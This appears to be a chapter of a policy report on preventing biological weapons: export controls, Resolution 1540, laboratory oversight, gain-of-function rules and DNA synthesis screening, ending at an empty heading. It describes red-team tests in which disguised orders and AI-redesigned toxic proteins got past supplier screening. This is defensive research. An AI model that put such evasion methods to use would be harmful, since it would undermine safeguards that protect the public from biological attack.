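Many countries expected Article X to bring them equipment for peaceful biology, and to them the Australia Group looks like a set of rich suppliers deciding privately who may have it. Iran has made this complaint for decades, and India made it before joining the group. Delegations argued about it throughout the protocol talks of the 1990s, although most agreed that export controls had some value. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2022), titled a chapter on export decisions "Addressing the elephant in the room".

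The critics' objection to the procedure is reasonable, because countries outside the group have no say in rules that affect what they can buy. The buyer of the fermenter might never learn why Germany refused, and cannot appeal to any international body.

Members reply that their guidelines are "not intended to impede" trade that "could not contribute" to weapons or terrorism. Taken literally, this assurance covers very little trade, because almost any fermenter could contribute to a weapon. The actual test for refusing a licence is much narrower, and members would do better to defend that test. They can also cite Article III, under which a government that knowingly supplied a weapons programme would breach the Convention.

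Their other argument is that controls make trade possible. In 2002 the members said that non-discriminatory licensing lets legitimate trade expand "unhampered by proliferation fears", in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. A supplier may be more willing to sell advanced equipment to a country that will keep it from reaching anyone else. Brockmann points to a growing body of research on the economic benefits that countries appear to have gained from adopting full export controls. This argument works well for a country like Singapore, but not at all for one whose government the exporters distrust, even if its vaccine makers are honest.

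An example with invented figures shows how both sides can believe the record supports them. Suppose member governments receive 1,000 applications a year, two of them from weapons programmes. Officials refuse one of those two and mistakenly refuse 2 percent of the other 998, so they hinder one weapons programme and turn away about 20 honest buyers. An exporting government could consider that result worthwhile, and the 20 buyers could fairly call it unjust. The real figures might be far better or far worse. The group's yearly statements do not include the number of licences members grant or refuse. Publishing those totals would help the members' case if refusals are as rare as members suggest.

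In 2021, 2022 and 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolutions, proposed by China, on the "peaceful uses" of technology. Many governments understood them as criticism of the Australia Group and similar bodies. Brockmann thinks they attracted support partly because they combined many separate grievances, including sanctions and individual licensing decisions. No member of the Australia Group voted in favour, but India abstained all three times. Kazakhstan voted for all three although it had formally promised to follow the group's guidelines, which suggests that a government can apply the controls and still resent how they came about.

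In the current Working Group, India and Norway have been trying to draft a compromise. CBW Events reports that some importing countries want a way to challenge refusals, but a binding right of appeal looks unlikely. Refusals sometimes rest on secret intelligence, and no government will readily accept an order to sell equipment it believes is going into a weapon. Voluntary reporting seems easier to accept, but in August 2026 delegates were asking how burdensome it would be. One of the facilitators saw little room for agreement, describing "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone".

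### Suppliers outside the group

Russia and China do not belong to the Australia Group, which is the only one of the four multilateral export control bodies without Russia. Russia's absence has helped the group keep revising its lists, while the other three bodies have made little progress since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Australia Group members can also discuss suspicious Russian purchases without a Russian official present. In 2026 they named Russia, Iran and North Korea among the countries whose activities worried them.

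The disadvantage is that a buyer whom every member refuses can still try a country outside the group. Such a country can copy the group's lists, but it does not take part in the members' information sharing and consultation. China has had its own export rules for dual-use biological goods since 2002, but its officials do not receive the group's confidential notices of refusal and have no duty to consult Germany before approving a sale that Germany has turned down.

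Since 2014, countries outside the Australia Group have been able to declare that they will follow its guidelines. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro in 2025, but none of the three is a leading maker of biotechnology equipment. Singapore, which matters more to the trade and has advanced controls, attended part of the group's 2025 meeting but has neither joined nor made the declaration. Brockmann suggests that some governments see making the declaration as second-class membership, and its benefits are vague.

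Brockmann also worries that members may come to rely less on the group. Governments increasingly use export controls to compete economically, as with American restrictions on AI chips, and they often act alone or in smaller coalitions. That could weaken the common standard. It also makes it harder to persuade a sceptical importer that it was refused a fermenter only because of concerns about weapons.

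### What Resolution 1540 requires

The Australia Group covers only governments that choose to join it or copy its rules. In April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which applies to every member of the UN. The Council was responding to fears of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, which people took more seriously after the attacks of September 2001, and of private trafficking in weapons technology. Early in 2004 the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had admitted selling nuclear technology abroad through a private network. Existing treaties dealt mainly with what states did themselves.

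The resolution has three main demands:

- States must not support non-state actors that try to make, acquire, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things, to attempt them, or to help or pay for them.
- They must keep account of sensitive materials, protect them physically, police their borders, and control exports, transhipment and re-export, with penalties for those who break the rules.

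The export controls that the resolution requires cover more than sales to terrorists, so a country that complies may also hinder another government's weapons programme. But the resolution gives nobody a right to inspect a government's own laboratories, so a state could enforce a ban on its citizens making biological weapons while secretly running its own programme.

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it give binding orders in response to threats to peace. The duties therefore applied at once, including to the few states outside the Biological Weapons Convention, whereas a new treaty would have taken years to negotiate and bound only the states that joined. Several governments objected that fifteen countries were making law for everybody else. The Australia Group has faced a similar objection, but the Council, unlike the Group, has recognised authority under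 the Charter.

The resolution refers to items covered by treaties and multilateral "arrangements" or by national control lists, and has no list of its own. A government that had to write export rules quickly could therefore adopt the Australia Group's lists more or less unchanged. Many did, and the group's voluntary standard became the usual way to meet a worldwide obligation.

### The committee and its matrices

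The Council set up a committee of its fifteen members to monitor how states carry out the resolution, and a small group of experts does much of the work. The committee's current mandate runs to the end of November 2032. By November 2025, 185 states had sent it at least one report and eight had sent none, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025).

The experts use these reports and other official information to fill in a matrix for each country, a long table with a field for each thing the resolution requires. An "X" in a field means the committee has found evidence of a relevant measure. A question mark means the evidence is incomplete or may not be relevant, and a blank means there is too little information. The country can comment on its matrix, and the committee publishes it only with the country's consent.

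The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* warns that the tables are "not a tool for measuring compliance". An "X" does not show that a country has fully met the duty in question. A blank may mean that the country has no law, or that it has a law but has not reported it. If Xs become more common, governments may have passed new laws or got better at describing old ones.

The committee's comprehensive reviews draw on the matrices. The committee shortened the matrix template in 2017, between the 2016 and 2022 reviews, so totals from the two are not fully comparable. The committee's chair said that the 2022 review had identified significant progress but that full implementation remained a long-term task. The next review is due by December 2027, and the committee published its plan for it in December 2025.

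Most of the committee's practical work is helping governments that ask for it. It matches their requests with offers from 46 states and 20 international organisations. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2024), the committee has also passed it requests about biological weapons since 2021, and the unit has answered all of them. Yet the committee had received only five new requests in 2025 by the November briefing. The problem seems to be too few requests rather than too few offers, perhaps because overstretched ministries have nobody to work out what they need.

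The committee is also slow. Its first guide to export controls, which is not binding, appeared in September 2025, more than 21 years after the resolution made such controls compulsory. The 1540 Committee's *What's New?* (2025) shows that the committee had no elected chair that year until about the start of June.

### A law with nobody to apply it

A country's parliament might copy the Australia Group's lists into law and set a ten-year prison term for exporting the listed goods without a licence. But the country might have no licensing office, no customs officers who have ever seen a fermenter, and no inspectors visiting its laboratories. A dealer in such a country might import a fermenter from Germany and want to sell it to a buyer in a third country.

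The Australia Group could make a difference before the fermenter leaves Germany. Under its guidelines, German officials should consider how effective the other country's controls are, so they could refuse the licence or insist on approving any resale. They would need to know that the country had no staff to enforce its impressive law, and an embassy might be able to tell them. These restrictions could also make it hard for the country's hospitals and vaccine makers to buy equipment, because their government had not hired anyone to do the enforcement.

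The group can do little once the fermenter has arrived. It would not admit a country that cannot show adequate licensing and enforcement, but that country could still declare that it follows the guidelines because, as Brockmann notes, nobody verifies these declarations. It would then be listed alongside Kazakhstan, Albania and Montenegro even though it had no one to stop the dealer.

The country is failing to comply with Resolution 1540, which requires states to enforce their laws as well as pass them. Its matrix might still look quite good, because the new law would probably earn an "X" in several fields. The enforcement fields might stay blank or contain a question mark, and a careful reader could guess from them what was wrong. But the committee would not announce a violation, and its experts could visit only if the government invited them.

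If the government is willing but poor, it could gain a great deal by inviting outside help. The committee and its experts visited four countries in the year to November 2025 to help them plan their next steps. Donors could pay for training, and an experienced neighbour could show customs officers what to look for. Botswana and South Africa held an exercise of this kind on export and border controls in 2025, and the Philippines and Singapore have reviewed each other's export controls. Officials who visit each other's offices are much more likely to notice an empty licensing department than experts reading a law in New York. But a government that prefers to leave the department empty, perhaps because a minister profits from the dealer's trade, does not have to invite anybody.

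## Laboratory safety and the review of risky research

Export controls cannot stop a scientist who already works with a dangerous pathogen in a laboratory that acquired it legally. Other rules cover how laboratory staff handle pathogens, who may have access to them and, increasingly, which experiments a government will fund.

### Protecting people, protecting germs, choosing experiments

Biosafety prevents accidental infections and leaks, while laboratory biosecurity prevents thieves and staff from stealing or misusing germs. In a tuberculosis laboratory, biosafety measures include the mask and airflow that keep bacteria out of a technician's lungs, and biosecurity measures include the locked freezer and the record of who opened it. The two can conflict, since a sign that warns firefighters about dangerous germs also helps a thief find them.

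Whether a laboratory should do a particular experiment is a separate question from biosafety and biosecurity. A clean, well-guarded laboratory can still create a more dangerous microbe or publish results that others could misuse. Specialists call such legitimate work dual-use research of concern if its results could be directly misused to do serious harm. A committee usually judges it by reading the proposal before the work begins.

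Biologists grade laboratory precautions by four containment levels. Level 1 is an ordinary teaching laboratory with harmless microbes, and level 2 is for germs such as salmonella. Level 3 is for tuberculosis and other serious infections that spread through the air. Air flows into the laboratory, and staff work in ventilated cabinets. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, and staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the virus inside sealed cabinets. In the 2020 edition of its laboratory manual, the WHO moved away from assigning each germ a fixed level and asked laboratories to assess the risk of each procedure. The manual is only advice, but the WHO does regularly inspect two laboratories, one American and one Russian, because they hold the last official stocks of smallpox virus.

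American biosafety rules have a large gap. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, requires grant holders to follow guidelines for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so a laboratory that grows an unmodified pathogen may fall outside them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. Institutions would have to report any incident at biosafety level 3 or 4, including potential exposures (NIH, 2026). Comments closed in October 2026, and the old guidelines still apply.

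### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He was innocent, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him about $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit. By then investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the same institute and was in charge of the flask they had traced the spores to.

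Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010. No court tested the evidence, and the genetic tracing was not conclusive on its own.

If the Justice Department was right, most of the web could not have stopped the attack. Ivins's employer had given him the skills, the anthrax and a good reason to be in the laboratory at night. He didn't need to import equipment or steal a culture, and his institute's defensive work was legal under the Convention. Biosafety measures would have protected him while he prepared the spores.

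American law at the time concentrated on shipments. Congress had tightened it in 1996, after a man with white-supremacist links obtained plague bacteria by post, but a laboratory that already held a dangerous agent did not have to register unless it shipped the agent. Within weeks of the letters, Congress barred certain people, including convicted felons, from possessing listed agents. In 2002 it extended regulation to possession and use. The resulting system is the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with the agriculture department.

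### How the Select Agent Program works

A laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent or toxin must register, name a responsible official, and submit plans for safety, security and emergencies. Everyone who will have access needs a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks names and fingerprints against government databases. Inspectors visit before the laboratory starts work and normally at least every three years afterwards. Anyone who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registration can go to prison for up to five years, or ten if the law bars that person from having it. Violators can also face heavy fines, and officials can suspend or revoke a registration.

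These powers are much greater than any under the Biological Weapons Convention, and officials use them. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program oversaw 230 registered organisations, carried out 196 inspections and had 8,902 active risk assessments. It denied access to 18 people and referred 14 security matters to the FBI, but did not suspend or revoke any registrations. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses, eight of which turned out to be record-keeping errors. They also filed 273 reports of releases, none of which caused illness or spread outside a laboratory.

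The figures suggest that registered laboratories take reporting seriously, but they are weak evidence about theft, because someone can take a few cells, grow more and leave the original vial in place. Records can also be badly wrong without anyone noticing. In 2009 Ivins's old institute stopped most of its work to count its stocks and found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its database. Inspections have missed serious failures too. In 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that a registered army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, believing it was dead. The shipments reached nearly 200 laboratories in the United States and abroad.

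The FBI's new checks did not remove Ivins either, and he kept his access for several years after they began. The checks mainly screen for disqualifying facts such as a criminal record, and he had none. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists concluded that his psychiatric history should have kept him from working with anthrax, and that people responsible for checking had overlooked it.

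The government responded with Executive Order 13546 of 2010 (reproduced by CustomsMobile), which called for security in proportion to the risk of misuse, with as little harm as possible to legitimate work. Officials then put the most dangerous agents in a group called Tier 1. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and keep monitoring them for signs of trouble. About half of registered organisations now hold Tier 1 agents.

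This is a sensible answer to the Ivins case, but it depends on colleagues reporting one another and on managers judging character. Suppose one of those 8,902 people were dangerous, and a very good assessment flagged that person along with 2 percent of the others. Managers would also have to investigate about 178 harmless people. Staff might stop seeking help for depression if they feared losing their jobs. The US government also greatly increased biodefence spending after the letters, which gave many more people access to dangerous germs.

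The programme is also limited by its reliance on a list, because an unlisted or newly created microbe may be dangerous long before officials add it. *Catching Bugs*, a study of the programme by the AI policy institute IAPS, warns of the pitfalls of checklist-based rules compared with risk-based ones. But with a list, a laboratory knows exactly when it needs to register, and regulators have struggled to write equally clear rules based on the possible results of research.

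### The Fink report and the bird flu papers

In 2001 Australian scientists working on pest control reported that they had unexpectedly made a mouse virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Partly in response, the US National Academies asked a committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink to study how biology might be misused. In its 2004 report, the committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a germ resistant to drugs, make it more harmful, make it spread more easily, let it infect new species, help it escape diagnosis or detection, or help turn it into a weapon.

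The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing, starting with the biosafety committees that universities already had, and did not propose a ban. The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but for several years the government had no binding policy for reviewing risky research.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The scientists said the work would help health officials recognise a dangerous natural strain. Critics feared that a virus might escape by accident or that someone might copy the work to cause harm.

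In December 2011 the advisory board recommended publishing the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. This was the first major test of such advice, but nobody had a system for giving the details only to scientists who needed them, and a WHO meeting favoured full publication. The board reversed itself in March 2012, voting unanimously for publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to the journal, which he did under protest. Both papers appeared within three months of the board's reversal.

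By the time the board saw the papers, the viruses already existed and many people knew roughly what the teams had done. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government published two more policy documents soon after they resumed. Most governments could learn from this to review experiments before funding them.

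### From review to prohibition

The American rules changed repeatedly over the next fourteen years, mostly by widening what officials reviewed:

| Year | Research covered | What happened to a flagged project |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Work on 15 agents and toxins that might have one of seven effects | The funding agency reviewed it and could require precautions |
| 2014 | The same agents and effects | The scientist's own institution reviewed it as well |
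| 2017 | Work likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential | A health department panel advised on funding |
| 2024 | Many more agents and experiments | The institution and agency reviewed it, with extra review for possible pandemic pathogens |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, if the work could bring one of seven outcomes and serious harm to society | No federal money; an independent board reviews doubtful cases |

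The 2017 policy ended a pause in federal funding for some experiments on flu and related viruses. The pause had begun in October 2014, after government laboratories mishandled anthrax, bird flu and smallpox. The NIH said the research helped scientists understand fast-changing pathogens (The Verge, 2017). The new panel reviewed only a handful of projects, because few met its narrow definition.

A dispute in 2022 exposed another limit of federal review. Boston University scientists had combined parts of two coronavirus strains, and critics asked why no federal panel had examined the plan. The university replied that the rules did not cover the study because federal money had not paid for it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

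The 2024 policy was a compromise. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes it as broader than the old rules but narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had sought stricter controls since the bird flu papers, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) and complained mainly about secrecy. COGR, an association of research universities, objected to the burden on scientists and review committees.

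Universities had a year to prepare for the policy, which was to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered the policy's replacement within 120 days and required new rules on DNA screening. The order also covered "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful in certain ways. It directed agencies to stop funding this research in countries such as China and to suspend it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. The new policy was issued in July 2026, more than ten months late.

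The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes, if it could also seriously harm society:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms" built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules
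- weakening immunity or vaccination against it
- making it resist useful treatments or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

This list is very close to the seven effects in the 2012 policy, and most of it goes back to Fink. Fink's categories identified work for a committee to review closely, whereas the government will not fund work in the new categories. The ban also applies to any agent, not only those on a list of 15. Purely computational work remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign country or body of concern, but a plan to make a computer-designed organism falls under the policy.

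### One proposal under the 2026 rules

Suppose a university biologist wants NIH money to study how tuberculosis bacteria come to resist a new drug, and expects that resistant bacteria may appear during the work.

1. She compares the plan with the seven outcomes and must state her conclusion in writing. Drug resistance is on the list, so she decides that the work is potentially dangerous gain-of-function research.
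2. She and a university committee of at least five qualified members, none with a conflict of interest, write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. A designated university official certifies the application.
3. If the NIH is interested in funding the project, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan has to change the experiment so that it will not produce a prohibited outcome. Better locks or masks would not be enough.
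4. A single government-wide review board examines the plan. Its members include scientists, doctors, and specialists in law enforcement and national security. It should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or 30 in an expedited case such as a declared health emergency.
5. The NIH decides. If it pays, the university committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan.
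6. If the work unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of prohibited research, she must stop at once and tell the university and the NIH within 24 hours.

A researcher who conceals a problem, or fails to recognise and report one, could lose her grant and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Her university could face the same penalties. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, a law that lets the government recover up to three times its losses from fraud. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said their work raised no concern.

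Much of this procedure did not yet apply at the NIH in late November 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, told scientists to watch for agency guidance that had been due that month. Research the NIH had already flagged was still on hold.

### Too vague and too narrow

The tuberculosis project shows why scientists complain about the wording. Whether the board stops it depends partly on whether resistant bacteria "could result in significant negative societal consequences". One reviewer might point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and that other drugs exist, while another might say that a resistant strain in a city would be a disaster. According to a footnote in the policy, the benefits for medicine should be weighed against the harm, which is hard to reconcile with a flat ban on the same research.

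Lipsitch said the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon she thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down such broad categories of work would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

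Some evidence already supports the complaint. In 2025 the NIH suspended more than 40 grants under the executive order. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them and reported that an NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so delaying this research could lead to deaths. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* says the paused work was already under heavy review.

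The government replies that it has replaced several complicated policies with "a single, clear standard". ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, also says the policy is not intended to impede basic research or the development of vaccines and treatments. The definitions help scientists somewhat, because "potential" research covers only work in which experts would expect a listed outcome with more than trivial likelihood. The board will also publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which could gradually show where the line is. In the meantime, a university's lawyers have strong reason to discourage borderline projects, since the penalties for a wrong guess are severe and nobody has seen a decision yet.

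Other critics worry that the policy leaves out companies that take no federal money, which can do any of the seven kinds of work without breaking it. The government admits that it would need new legislation to stop such work, and for now it strongly encourages private laboratories to adopt equivalent reviews. The American magazine Reason (2025) points out that moving oversight outside the departments that fund the research would also require Congress to act. Under the 2026 policy, those departments set up the "independent" board themselves.

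Federal money has influence well beyond the projects it pays for. Universities that receive life-science funding must now check all their biology research, whoever funded it, for prohibited work and report it each year. That requirement would probably have covered the Boston study, although the university could still have gone ahead. The United States also funds foreign laboratories, as it did Fouchier's in the bird flu case. Agencies must now refuse to fund work in countries of concern and may fund it elsewhere only if safety and security match American standards. But a foreign laboratory with its own money can ignore these rules, and strict American rules might drive some research abroad.

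### Other countries

Most governments have no comparable system. The 2021 Global Health Security Index, from the NTI and Johns Hopkins University, found no national laws, responsible agencies or official assessments concerning dual-use research in 94 percent of 195 countries. Many of those countries do little advanced work on pathogens, so the figure overstates how widespread the danger is.

A better comparison is among countries with level-4 laboratories. In 2021 the biosecurity researchers Filippa Lentzos and Gregory Koblentz counted 23 countries with such laboratories in operation, under construction or planned. Of these, only Australia, Canada and the United States had national policies for overseeing dual-use research. Britain, Germany and Switzerland had more limited arrangements, such as funders that ask applicants to consider how their research could be misused. China's biosecurity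 law, in force since April 2021, sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires approval or registration for riskier work, but outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly officials apply it.

A Canadian company cannot avoid oversight by paying for its own experiments, as an American company often can under US policy. Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires a licence for most work with disease-causing microbes, whether a university, company or government department does it. To get a licence, research laboratories must explain how they will manage dual-use risks, and inspectors can enter to check.

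## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Licences and funding rules apply to the laboratory that does an experiment, and another layer of the web applies to the companies that supply its DNA. A biologist who needs a gene often enters its sequence on a company's website, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Before shipping, the company can check the requested sequence and the customer's identity.

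### Why DNA suppliers are a chokepoint

DNA stores genetic information as a sequence of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides and usually written as letters. Some viruses have very short sequences. The one that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters, compared with 3 billion in the human genome. A skilled person with the right synthetic DNA may therefore be able to make a virus without a sample of it, and rules about who may hold samples would do little to prevent that.

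Synthetic DNA is the best point in the supply chain at which to stop an attacker, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Staff at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds DNA security, wrote it, so they are hardly neutral, but they compared DNA with more than 200 alternatives, from pipettes to safety cabinets. Every biology laboratory buys pipettes, so an order for them reveals almost nothing, whereas a DNA order includes the sequence the buyer wants. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make well, and only about 200 companies sell it.

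Someone who has the DNA is still far from having a weapon. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) notes that some specialists have long doubted the danger, because the work takes practical skill that people cannot easily learn from instructions. People can also get pathogens in other ways. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so screening is precautionary.

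### What a supplier checks

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene 900 letters long. The supplier's software compares it with databases of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The supplier also confirms the customer's identity and looks for warning signs, such as an odd delivery address or a name on a sanctions list.

If the software flags the gene, a trained person examines the match, because harmless microbes share many genes with dangerous relatives. The reviewer may ask the customer what the gene is for and whether the university has approved the project. A vaccine researcher can usually answer in one email. If the answers are unconvincing, the company refuses the order and can report it to the authorities (in the United States, the FBI). It keeps records either way so investigators can later trace the DNA.

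Deciding which sequences belong in the database is the hard part. In 2010 a committee of the US National Academies found that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether it would make an organism dangerous. Early American guidance therefore flagged any sequence that matched a regulated pathogen more closely than any other organism. That rule catches many harmless genes. Companies also drew up their lists independently, as *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out, so one company might query an order that another would fill.

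Checking customers costs more than checking sequences, which free software can do. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. The difference matters to a company selling cheap DNA on a thin margin.

### How company practice became federal policy

In 2002 three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, using the virus's published genetic sequence. The synthetic virus paralysed or killed mice. One of the scientists, Eckard Wimmer, said the work was a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing".

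Some companies were already checking orders. After the anthrax attacks, the American firm Blue Heron Biotech tried out software that compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist had a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. The whole genome has about 185,000 letters, so the piece was harmless, but the story embarrassed the industry.

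Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to prevent misuse and, according to Epstein and colleagues, to head off badly drafted laws. A 2004 American law against making smallpox defined the virus so loosely that the definition arguably covered the vaccine, and suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a serious crime.

In 2009 the industry disagreed about how carefully to screen orders. A German association wanted experts to examine suspicious matches. Two big manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster, cheaper check that used only software to compare orders with a prepared list. Critics said this was weaker than what many firms already did, and the two companies dropped the idea within months. That November they helped to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required human review of worrying matches, checks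 on customers and eight years of records. Competition between standards did not favour the cheaper one in this case, though it easily could have.

Federal rules followed the industry's and gradually widened:

| US policy | Legal force | Shortest sequence to detect | Sequences of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Voluntary | 200 letters, in double-stranded DNA | Those of regulated pathogens and toxins |
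| 2023 guidance | Voluntary | 50 letters, in DNA or RNA | Harmful sequences from unregulated organisms as well |
| 2024 framework | Condition of federal research funding | 200 letters, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Regulated agents' genes known to contribute to harm, with others to follow |
| 2026 policy | Condition of federal research funding, with outside testing | 50 letters, in DNA or RNA | A list that a federal agency maintains |

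The government's biosecurity advisers recommended tying research money to screening in December 2006. Officials preferred voluntary guidance because it was easier to update and needed no new regulator. The first funding condition came almost 18 years later and relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. It was due to start on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, Executive Order 14292 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, but they took 18 months. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from academic researchers who no longer knew which guidance applied.

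### Tests of the checks

Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the best-known test of suppliers. They ordered DNA fragments from 38 companies, altering the orders to make them harder to recognise. Together, the fragments could have yielded the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. In May 2024 they reported that 36 of the companies were willing to supply the DNA, including 12 members of the industry consortium.

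The consortium called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders came from people connected with prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had carried out their checks correctly. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the buyer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. The disagreement matters because a company may have shipped an order because it recognised the sequence but trusted MIT, or because it noticed nothing, and a count of shipments cannot distinguish between the two. IFP reports that several studies done with industry and government confirm that screening is inadequate, but these are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check them.

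Interviews with 18 DNA suppliers, also published in 2024, support a milder version of the criticism. The companies treated every order as potentially dangerous until they had checked it, but the sensitivity of their checks varied a good deal. The interviewers blamed this variation on the lack of standardised oversight.

In October 2025 a team from Microsoft, the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and IDT, and several developers of screening software published a different kind of test in *Science*. They used AI to redesign harmful proteins so that the sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins might still work. Some screening programs missed many of the redesigned versions. The team then helped develop a fix, and in a second round of testing the updated software flagged all but about 3 percent.

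The whole test took place on computers, so nobody knows how many of the designs would have worked in a living cell. Companies would also still check any customer who ordered one of the missed designs. But Zakaria and colleagues report that in later tests of updated software, some programs performed better than others. The 3 percent figure describes one set of designs at one time, and developers will have to repeat the exercise as AI design improves.

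AI developers could make the checks easier. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. A supplier could look for the mark, though only designs from cooperating developers would carry it.

### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The policy takes effect in stages and comes into full force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

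- Suppliers must put orders of 50 letters or more through a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. They must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them. It will also test suppliers and screening services by trying to get past their checks.
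- Verified services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report concerns that they cannot resolve.
- Benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, must refuse any job that a verified service has not authorised. Limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST has checked.
- A violation can cost a researcher federal funding at once and for up to five years. It can also count against the whole institution, and the False Claims Act applies, as it does to the rules on risky research.

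The most important change is that NIST's tests will replace suppliers' declarations about their own screening. Under the 2024 framework, a company could declare that it screened properly, much as governments report on themselves in the Convention's yearly forms, and no federal body had a procedure for checking. The tests will bring outside verification to part of the web of prevention, but only for companies that want federally funded customers.

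NIST may struggle to do this in time. Its duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told *Science* he doubts that the money is certain, according to the Chinese newspaper report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Endy still called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt also welcomed it, but found some key wording vague and expected a lot of extra work for universities' biosafety staff.

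The immunologist Gigi Gronvall pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require them to. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

### Buyers without federal money

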